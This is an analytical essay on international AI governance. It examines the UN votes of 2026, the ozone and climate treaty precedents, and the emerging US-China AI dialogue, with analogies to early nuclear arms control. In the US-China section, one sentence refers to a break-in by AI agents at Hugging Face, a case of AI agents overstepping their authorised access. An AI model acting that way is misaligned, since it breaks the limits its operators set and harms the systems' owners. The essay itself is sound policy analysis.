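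Türkiye made the plainest request for a treaty when President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan told the Assembly on 22 September that a common legal framework was long overdue and asked for a UN convention on AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the positions of eleven governments that week and reports no other such request. Several of the other governments cared more about who writes the rules and who gets the technology. Barbados wanted rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa wanted a stake for Africa and pointed to the minerals it supplies. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Bangladesh warned that the digital divide could turn into an AI divide.

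Others were wary of restraint itself. Nigeria's vice president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." India defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem, and Argentina promised not to regulate in advance. Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". These countries would probably be hard to win over with a treaty that only restrained development. They would want something in return, such as computing power, training or money, and the country most opposed to a treaty is among those best able to provide it.

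### What the November vote showed

In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft contained no rules for developers. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), it would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI in development, and it addressed support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

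Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the resolution as a stand against a monopoly on AI by a few states and companies, according to a Russian state media report (Алешин, 2026, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*). The objections were mostly about process. On the European Union's behalf, Ireland objected that the text was out of line with what states had previously committed to, and that it tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had properly begun. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Britain said it lacked consensus, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural. Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay also voted against it.

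Some states were less hostile. Mexico voted yes but asked that the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue be respected. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue.

This vote doesn't show how states would vote on an AI treaty. Some of the 57 might support one from another sponsor, and some of the 79 might oppose real limits. Disagreement that day also extended beyond AI. Only one of the committee's thirteen texts passed without a vote, and even a draft on sand and dust storms drew three votes against. Still, the Assembly had agreed on AI without a vote three times in 2024 and 2025, and in 2026 it could not do so on a text that required almost nothing of anyone.

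The committee's approval was only a recommendation to the plenary, which normally considers such drafts in December. In the previous session, the plenary considered dozens in a day, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. The plenary rarely reverses a committee because the same governments vote in both.

### The Red Lines deadline

The most ambitious timetable for the UN came from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which three research and advocacy groups launched during the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2025. It asked governments to agree on things that AI must never do or be used for, and to have the agreement in operation, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates. Their examples of possible red lines included putting AI in charge of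 nuclear weapons and letting AI systems replicate themselves.

In early December 2026, less than a month before the deadline, governments had made no such agreement, and the Assembly had not authorized anyone to negotiate one. American opposition seems a better explanation than lack of time. Fifteen months would have been very short for a treaty, but the call did not require a treaty, and the Assembly can adopt a declaration within months, as it did on AI in 2024.

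A narrow ban still had support. At the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that all countries prohibit the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Agreement on that may well be possible, partly because it would change little: the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any means. Governments are much further apart on a stronger ban that would require developers to test their models for the ability to help develop these weapons and withhold those that fail.

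### Autonomous weapons, where one state could say no

Since 2014, governments have discussed weapons that choose and attack targets without human control under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. A formal expert group began work in 2017 and agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. In 2021 many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but others, including Russia and the United States, refused. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate elements of an "instrument" and left open whether it would be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a legally binding agreement by 2026.

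The parties met again in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit machines that kill without human control, but the proposal failed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the meeting instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

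Most of the same states have also voted on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly, which gives some idea of the consensus rule's effect here. In December 2024 they adopted a resolution arranging further consultations in New York, by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against it, and a year later the United States joined the opponents. The handful of states that lost heavily in the Assembly could still stop a treaty negotiation in Geneva, because decisions there required consensus.

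A vote on a mandate would probably have been closer, since supporting consultations is easier than supporting a treaty. Even so, the majority could have moved to the Assembly years ago, and it mostly stayed in Geneva because it wanted the military powers to take part. After twelve years, it had neither their participation nor a treaty among the other states.

### Cybercrime, where both sides could block

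The cybercrime convention started with a vote much like that of November 2026. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to adopt a Russian resolution setting up a negotiating committee. The United States and the European Union opposed it because they argued that the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention already covered the subject, and they feared a treaty that would help governments police speech online.

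The sponsors could open the talks by simple majority, but they could not control how the talks would make decisions. In May 2021 the Assembly accepted an amendment from Brazil under which the committee would seek consensus and, if that failed, adopt decisions by two thirds of those voting. Under this rule, no single state could block a decision, but either side could. The sponsors' side had cast 57% of the votes in 2019 and the opponents 43%, so neither could reach two thirds without gaining support.

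Both sides negotiated seriously. Russia had wanted a long list of offences, including some about extremist content. The final text has a much shorter list, takes a good deal from the Budapest Convention and contains a clause against using the treaty to suppress human rights. In the last session, in August 2024, Iran forced votes on deleting some of the safeguards and lost by wide margins. Under a consensus rule, Iran could have held up the whole treaty. The committee then adopted the text without a vote, and the Assembly did the same on 24 December 2024, five years after the mandate.

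The convention opened for signature in 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, and needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. The United States had not blocked the text's adoption, but it did not sign at the opening ceremony in Hanoi. Human rights groups still object that the treaty requires states to share electronic evidence on a wide range of crimes, with too few protections.

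The precedent is encouraging on procedure, because it shows that a bitterly contested mandate can lead to a text that nobody votes against. It is less encouraging on substance. The opponents had strong reasons to keep negotiating, since their police needed evidence from abroad and a bad treaty could have harmed their companies and citizens. They also gave up little, because most of the offences in the final text were already crimes under their own law. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the treaty was fairly shallow for them.

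### Cloning, where agreement on the core was not enough

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, the creation of a child as a genetic copy of another person. Nearly every government supported a ban, and the General Assembly, which could decide by majority vote, set up a committee open to all UN members.

States disagreed about whether the treaty should also ban cloning human embryos for medical research, which is done without any intention of producing a child. The United States, Costa Rica and many others wanted to ban both kinds of cloning, and argued that banning only reproductive cloning would implicitly approve the research. Britain, China, Belgium and others wanted to protect the research. France and Germany suggested banning reproductive cloning first and dealing with the rest later, but supporters of a total ban refused because they would lose their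 leverage.

In November 2003 a motion to postpone the matter for two years passed in committee by 80 votes to 79. A year later the two camps gave up on a treaty and turned to a declaration. The Assembly adopted it in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. France, which had helped start the talks, voted against it. Britain and China also voted against it and said they would continue to allow the research.

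The majority rule let one camp win the last vote, but the states it most wanted to restrain could ignore the result. The narrow ban that nearly all states supported never became a UN treaty. An AI red line on biological weapons could fail in a similar way if some states won't agree to it without a limit on AI development, and others won't agree without guaranteed access to the technology.

### What a vote would settle for AI

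The size of the majority was a poor guide to what followed.

| Vote in the General Assembly | Yes | No | Abstained | Yes, as a share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning declaration, 2005 | 84 | 34 | 37 | 71% |
| Mandate for a cybercrime treaty, 2019 | 79 | 60 | 33 | 57% |
| Resolution on autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 98% |
| AI governance draft, 2026 (in committee) | 79 | 57 | 47 | 58% |

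States have a treaty on the subject with 57% support but not on the one with 98%. The voting rule explains much of that difference, but the cloning case shows that it can't explain all of it. The two sides in the cybercrime talks also agreed on some points and were willing to put those in writing without settling the rest.

A two-thirds rule therefore seems the best choice for an AI treaty. No single government, including Russia or the United States, could block a text. If states divided as they did in November 2026, however, the 57 opponents together could block it, so its sponsors would have to win over at least some European governments. Under a consensus rule, which Russia requested at the Security Council, the negotiations would more likely resemble the autonomous weapons talks.

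No voting rule can make the United States ratify a treaty. It wanted something from other governments in the cybercrime talks, but on AI it mainly wants them not to interfere. This could change if a serious incident made it depend on other countries' reports, or if a UN treaty began to affect American companies' access to foreign markets. Otherwise, the Assembly would most likely produce a treaty covering incident reporting, common terms and help for poorer countries, which would be widely accepted but shallow. At the pace of the cybercrime talks, a mandate adopted in late 2027 would produce a text in late 2032, with ratification still to follow.

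## Can a weak first treaty be tightened later?

A shallow treaty would be worth more if its members later deepened it. States sometimes plan for this by starting with a framework convention and adding protocols, as they did for the ozone layer from 1985 and for the climate from 1992. The ozone parties ended nearly all production of the chemicals they set out to control, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than two thirds since the climate convention.

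### Why many proposals for AI begin with a framework

Governments can usually agree on aims long before they agree on limits. Villalobos and Maas (2024) write in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that a framework convention normally contains shared objectives, broad duties such as taking "measures" against the problem, and a conference of the parties that oversees the treaty and negotiates protocols. The conference may be the most valuable part, because with it governments don't need a new mandate each time they want to go further. Meanwhile, scientists can study the problem and officials can get used to exchanging data.

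Villalobos and Maas add that detailed rules written too early could lock in a mistake for decades. They also hope that one broad convention would prevent a split between an American-led treaty on model safety and a Chinese-led one on sharing AI's benefits.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a proposal from a Canadian think tank, lists nine possible protocols. It calls for one of them straight away, on AI that could cause a catastrophe, because the harm would be so severe and might be only a few years away. Under this protocol, AI systems of manageable risk would need a licence, more dangerous ones could run only in a joint international laboratory, and nobody could build the most dangerous until adequate safeguards existed. A core group of states could adopt it first.

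*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), written for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, proposes a UN platform that would establish states' obligations gradually through conventions. It cites the climate convention as an example, a discouraging choice given that convention's record.

The main objection is that a framework causes delay. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states resort to a framework because they are deadlocked, so the talks on a protocol will probably be long and difficult too. Some governments may also treat the vague first duties as all they will ever have to do. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is a framework convention, and according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), it creates no duty aimed at general-purpose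 AI.

*New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes starting with a specific treaty against loss of control, which would have to include the United States and China. A framework convention might be proposed later for wider problems such as mass unemployment.

### From Vienna to Montreal

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. When treaty talks began in 1982, governments couldn't agree on what to limit, and each side proposed the measure that would least affect its own industry. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in spray cans, a use they had mostly given up already. The European Community, whose factories had plenty of spare capacity, wanted a cap on production capacity.

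The Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on any chemical. Its parties promised to take appropriate measures, do research and share data. But the conference also passed a resolution calling for talks on a protocol, to finish by 1987 if possible. This answers much of Matz-Lück's objection, because the governments had already scheduled the next negotiation when they signed the weak treaty.

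Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica in spring had fallen by about a third. The discovery made the problem more urgent, though nobody had proved that CFCs were the cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Each party had to hold its consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level and, from 1998, to 50%. Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the last cut would go ahead unless two thirds of the parties voting, together accounting for at least two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise, so a small group of reluctant states could not stop it.

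To enter into force, the protocol needed ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption. No large producer country therefore had to fear taking on duties while most of its competitors stayed out. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989, less than sixteen months after signature.

From 1990 the parties banned imports of CFCs from countries that had not joined. Later they also banned CFC exports to those countries and imports from them of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Countries outside the treaty were exempt if they could show that they were following its rules anyway. In Barrett's model, a large coalition is stable only with this kind of penalty.

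Developing countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply. China and India still refused to join, because they expected to need a lot of cheap refrigerators and thought the countries that had caused the problem should pay. In London in 1990, the parties created a Multilateral Fund to cover the extra cost of switching. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

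### How the parties tightened it

The most unusual part of the *Montreal Protocol* is its procedure for adjustments. Under Article 2, the parties can use expert assessments to decide on deeper or faster cuts in chemicals the protocol already covers. If they try and fail to reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds majority. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, without a new ratification. In 1987 the majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals. Since the London changes, it has had to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others.

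New chemicals require an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The London amendment of June 1990 took more than two years to enter into force, and then only for the 20 or more states that had ratified it, whereas an adjustment that the parties agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992 took effect for all of them ten months later. LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* lists five amendments since 1987.

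Through these steps the original 50% cut became a complete phase-out of CFCs, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones. In 2009 the two ozone treaties became the first treaties that every UN member state had ratified. The latest amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, also covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes for CFCs that do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate.

Parties have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the protocol controls. In 2025 the Antarctic ozone hole was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992, according to a World Meteorological Organization bulletin reported by Xinhua. Weather increased ozone loss in 2026, but the long-term recovery is still on track, according to NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency. Full recovery will take decades because CFCs stay in the air for so long.

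The protocol also exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, and some of these leak. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that such leaks, together with space debris, could delay full recovery by up to a decade.

### Why the producers changed sides

Substitutes made the phase-out fairly cheap, but in 1987 most of them were not yet on the market. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had looked for substitutes in the 1970s and largely stopped around 1981, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it publicly supported international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them. In March 1988, after a scientific panel linked CFCs to ozone loss, DuPont announced it would stop making them.

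DuPont had commercial as well as scientific reasons to support a global limit on CFCs. It expected the United States to regulate CFCs in any case, and a global rule would hold its foreign competitors to the same limits. The substitutes were also harder to make and sold for more, which suited a company with a large research budget. Some customers then found that they could manage without CFCs or the substitutes. Electronics firms, for example, learned to make circuit boards that did not need cleaning with CFCs.

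The expectation of a rule first created a market for substitutes, and the substitutes then made a stricter rule acceptable. A weak first treaty on AI can start the same process if companies believe that a stronger one is coming.

### The same design on climate

The climate convention of 1992 used the same two-step method. Rich countries agreed to aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000, but they were not bound to do so. At the first conference of the parties, in 1995, governments decided that the coming protocol would add new duties only for rich countries. The US Senate responded in July 1997 by voting 95 to 0 for a resolution against any treaty that left developing countries without commitments.

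The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 tightened an earlier, weaker climate treaty. It bound rich countries to bring their emissions about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. The United States signed it but never ratified. To enter into force, Kyoto needed ratification by rich countries that together accounted for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, the largest emitter, accounted for 36%, so the treaty could take effect without it as long as Russia joined. Russia ratified in late 2004, and Kyoto entered into force in February 2005.

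Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in 2012, when it was on course to miss its target, and faced no penalty. Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The targets for that period required an amendment with 144 ratifications, which entered into force on 31 December 2020, the period's last day.

The countries that remained bound by Kyoto targets met them as a group, largely because Soviet industry had collapsed after 1990. This is consistent with Downs and colleagues' argument that compliance is often high when treaties require little change. China's emissions, which Kyoto did not limit, nearly tripled from 1997 to 2012.

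The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced negotiated targets with ones that each state sets for itself. States report on their progress and submit a new target every five years, but have no legal duty to achieve their targets. These terms attracted nearly every state, and the agreement entered into force in less than a year. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

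Greenhouse gas emissions reached the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the UN Environment Programme's annual assessment, as reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). About two thirds of countries have submitted new pledges, which would cut emissions by 11 to 15% by 2035 if fully kept. Limiting the overshoot and returning to 1.5°C of warming by 2100 would require a 45% cut. The United States had the largest increase of any country in 2025, mostly because it burned more coal (The Irish Times' *‘Sobering’: Carbon emissions from oil, gas and coal continue to rise* (2026)).

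The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2026, 0.4% less than the year before. Part of the fall comes from the conflict with Iran, which cut oil use and will probably have only a short-term effect. The rest comes from the growth of solar and wind power, which should last. The UN assessment notes that both have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement, and finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. As clean energy gets cheaper, the climate problem may become more like the ozone problem.

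### What made the difference

Both sets of treaties began with a framework, so that can't be why one worked so much better than the other. The protocols also differed, in ways that negotiators could control. Kyoto had no trade limits on countries that stayed out, no later duties for developing countries and no way to tighten its targets without ratification.

But the nature of the problem limited those choices. Factories made about a million tonnes of CFCs a year in the 1980s, and a country could stop trading them with non-members at little cost. Fossil fuels go into almost everything that countries trade. If Kyoto's members had cut off trade with the United States in 2001, they would have harmed themselves far more than American emissions harmed them.

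The expected benefits to the United States, the most important country, also differed between the two protocols. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer, at a cost of about $21 billion. For Kyoto, the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer put the American benefits at $12 billion and the costs at $325 billion. Many economists now think such early estimates put the damage from warming much too low, but they help explain why the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously and never voted on Kyoto.

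### Which pattern would AI follow?

| Feature | Ozone in the 1980s | Climate since 1992 | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | Power stations, vehicles, factories and farms in every country | Three leading American companies and dozens of Chinese developers |
| Substitutes | Close to market, and soon affordable | Expensive at first, now often competitive | None for the most capable systems; safer ways of building and running them may exist |
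| Who gains from restraint | Each large country, even if it acts alone | Mostly other countries and later generations | Everyone, if the danger is great; otherwise rivals who carry on |
| Can anyone measure the harm in advance? | Fairly well, by theory and then by direct measurement | Yes, with growing precision | Tests can show some dangerous abilities, but not how likely a disaster is |

The number of producers makes AI more like ozone, where a weak treaty was later tightened. Frontier AI seems to involve less diverse actors than the climate does, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists more diverse actors among the reasons why AI is harder to govern. Few companies can train the most capable systems, and almost all of them depend on chips from a single manufacturer, so treaty members could impose something like Montreal's trade limits by refusing to sell chips to non-members. The resemblance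 weakens once a system exists, because anyone who obtains a finished model's files can copy them in an afternoon, which was never possible with a CFC factory.

Whether AI developers would have a substitute to sell depends on what the treaty requires. A duty to test models and guard them against theft would leave them with a product, and the largest developers might welcome a rule that also raised their competitors' costs, as DuPont did. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have already asked for common testing standards. A cap on how capable AI systems may become looks more like the climate problem in 1997, because it offers developers no substitute and the companies closest to the cap would lose the most.

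For now, the gains from restraint also resemble those in the climate case, because a government that halts frontier AI alone may only hand the lead to someone else. The race can make AI even harder to govern than the climate, because a country could gain a decisive advantage over the rest by leading in AI, but not by burning more coal. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, rates the governance of transformative AI as a harder coordination problem than climate change or nuclear weapons, but these ratings are Dasdan's own judgements, so they add little to the argument.

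Measurement probably matters less than people expect. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had proved what caused the ozone hole, and decades of increasingly exact climate science have not produced deep cuts in emissions. Measurement did help the parties tighten the ozone treaty once it existed. The equivalent for AI would be agreed tests of dangerous abilities, and a framework convention could start work on these early.

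A weak first treaty on AI could be strengthened later on testing, security and incident reporting, where governments give up little by complying. It would more likely stall on limits to development, though that could change if governments came to fear losing control of AI more than falling behind their rivals.

### What AI negotiators could copy

Villalobos and Maas would write precise duties into the convention wherever states already agree, and require the parties to negotiate a list of protocols, perhaps by fixed dates. They would also make access to markets, or to some of AI's benefits, depend on compliance. The parties to the ozone treaties took similar steps in each case.

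The entry-into-force rule would need changes. If an AI treaty required ratification by states with two thirds of the world's AI computing power, the United States could block its entry into force but China could not. To give China that power, the clause would have to name China or set the share above 90%.

Adjustment by vote would be the most useful feature to copy. The treaty could list its capability thresholds in an annex and let the parties change them without ratification, so an American president would not need another Senate vote. The ozone procedure would still be slow for AI. It requires six months' notice of a proposal and normally another six months before a decision takes effect, so each change normally takes at least a year. Large states would also want votes weighted in their favour, as they had in 1987. If the weights followed computing power, the United States could block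 any change.

Parties to an AI treaty might also have to loosen its rules, which parties to the ozone treaty hardly had to consider. Nobody expected CFCs to become safe, but researchers may learn to build very capable AI safely, and every year of restriction would then delay its benefits. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and ozone, and found that none sets conditions under which the whole treaty would end. For AI, Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out when development can safely resume. Governments may find strict limits easier to accept if the treaty also specifies how they could end.

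## Could the United States and China agree first and bring in the rest?

In the second route, the United States and China agree on rules between themselves and then bring in other states. Because they have most of the world's AI computing power, even a narrow deal between them could restrain more frontier development than a broad UN treaty without them. In 2026 their governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of incidents, but neither published any limit on its developers.

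### Why start with two?

In a two-party deal, each government has only one rival to watch and can respond to cheating by resuming development. Neither has to win over states that care more about the digital divide or about who runs the talks. But other countries would still have to join, or developers could move to one outside the deal.

The gentlest way for the United States and China to spread their agreement is to open it for other states to sign. States with no frontier AI would give up little by joining. As an incentive, the two governments could reserve future chips and models for states that accept the rules, since American companies design the best AI chips and Chinese companies publish capable models that anyone can download. They could also pressure states to join through sanctions, alliances, or the Security Council, where both have a veto and could back a rule for everyone.

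Supply and pressure can bring other countries in only if both governments use them. If Beijing supplied the countries that Washington refused, those countries would have little reason to join. The two governments currently compete to supply them.

### What the governments wrote down in September

Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade talks in the United States in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This was the first AI dialogue within the trade talks, but the two governments had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. After the trade talks, Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. He urged safeguards on AI, while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

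Afterwards each government published its own account of what they had agreed. The Chinese text is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American clause.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
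| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese wordings are close enough to suggest that officials negotiated them together. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a White House announcement that both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout. The difference is probably harmless, but researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, and a government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could exploit the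 discrepancy.

Neither text sets a deadline for a warning or requires a reply. Neither defines an incident, so we can't tell whether the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face would have counted as one. AI came seventh on the Chinese list of eight results.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who prepared the summit with Chinese officials, described something more ambitious. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that in September he named runaway AI agents among the risks the two sides should discuss. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due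 in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

### What officials said in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that it had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that China's foreign ministry said Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence".

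Trump's two positions are compatible, because rejecting rules for the whole world leaves room for an arrangement with China. But this route also requires extending the arrangement to the rest of the world, which he objects to. China has a different reservation. When a journalist asked in September whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for global governance, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

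The most substantial result of the Shenzhen meeting rests on Bessent's word. On 20 November he told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the scope of the understanding in two different ways. He said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The second version could allow a single drone to choose its own target.

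Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention a military understanding. Bessent may still be right, since governments summarise such meetings selectively, but the two governments have no common wording that either could hold the other to. Biden and Xi got slightly further in Lima in November 2024, when the White House recorded in writing that both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

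It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its November session, which Xinhua's account of Shenzhen does not mention. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) still described it as scheduled for that month. The September session was the only one that either government had clearly confirmed. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Meanwhile the competition continued. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent told CNBC that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. That may be true, but a limit on frontier development would directly affect the competition.

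### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. A group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power company, had concluded that inspectors alone could not stop a government from diverting uranium from peaceful uses to bombs. The group wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants.

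Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His version added a rule that no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which all countries would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and discuss controls separately, with the veto intact.

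Either order would have left one side exposed. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed with no way to check what the Soviet Union was doing. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because it would have achieved little without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

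A better sequence might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and probably intended to build a bomb whatever the United States offered.

Washington and Beijing would face the same question of who gives up what, and when. If both froze AI development where it stood, China would stay in second place. A common ceiling somewhat above the best Chinese models would let China advance to that level. Beijing would probably find this easier to accept than a freeze, and Washington harder. The gap is smaller this time, several months instead of several years, so the leader would give up less, but the follower also has more reason to hope it can win.

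### The IAEA, 1957

President Dwight Eisenhower revived the idea of an international atomic agency in his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953. The agency would help countries use nuclear energy but would leave existing arsenals alone. The Soviet Union at first refused to discuss the proposal until nuclear weapons were banned. The United States began drafting a statute with a small group of allies and uranium producers, and made it clear that they would go ahead without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union then joined the talks. A conference of 81 states approved the statute in October 1956, and the IAEA came into being in July 1957.

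The statute needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from among the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, so no single power could block it. Either the United States or China could block an AI treaty that needs both of them.

Governments could agree on the IAEA because it required little of them. Its inspectors could check only projects that the agency had helped or that governments had placed under its supervision. Even so, India and others objected that countries with nuclear weapons would escape such checks.

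The offer of technology also had a drawback. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. If Washington and Beijing rewarded members of an AI agreement with chips and advanced models, they could create the competitors they wanted to prevent.

### The hotline and the test ban, 1963

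During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow needed hours to get urgent messages to each other. On 20 June 1963 they signed a memorandum setting up a direct link, with an annex that specified the cable route, the teletype machines and the encryption. The link was working by 30 August. The two leaders first used it in a crisis in June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war.

No comparable annex for the AI channel was public ten weeks after the September summit. The AI channel also has a harder task than the 1963 hotline. In 1963 each leader wanted to explain what his own government was doing, but an AI incident usually starts inside a company, and a government can pass on only what the company has noticed and reported. A line is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American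 fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

The test ban took much longer than the hotline. From 1958 the two governments and Britain negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on underground tests, which could look like earthquakes on instruments. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, while the Soviet Union, which feared spying, would accept no more than three.

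In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union left out underground nuclear tests and finished a test ban treaty in Moscow in ten days. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Public alarm about radioactive fallout helped, as did the large series of tests that both sides had just completed. More than 100 states had signed by the time the treaty entered into force that October.

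France and China refused to join, and China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for decades. The treaty did a lot to reduce fallout but very little to slow the arms race.

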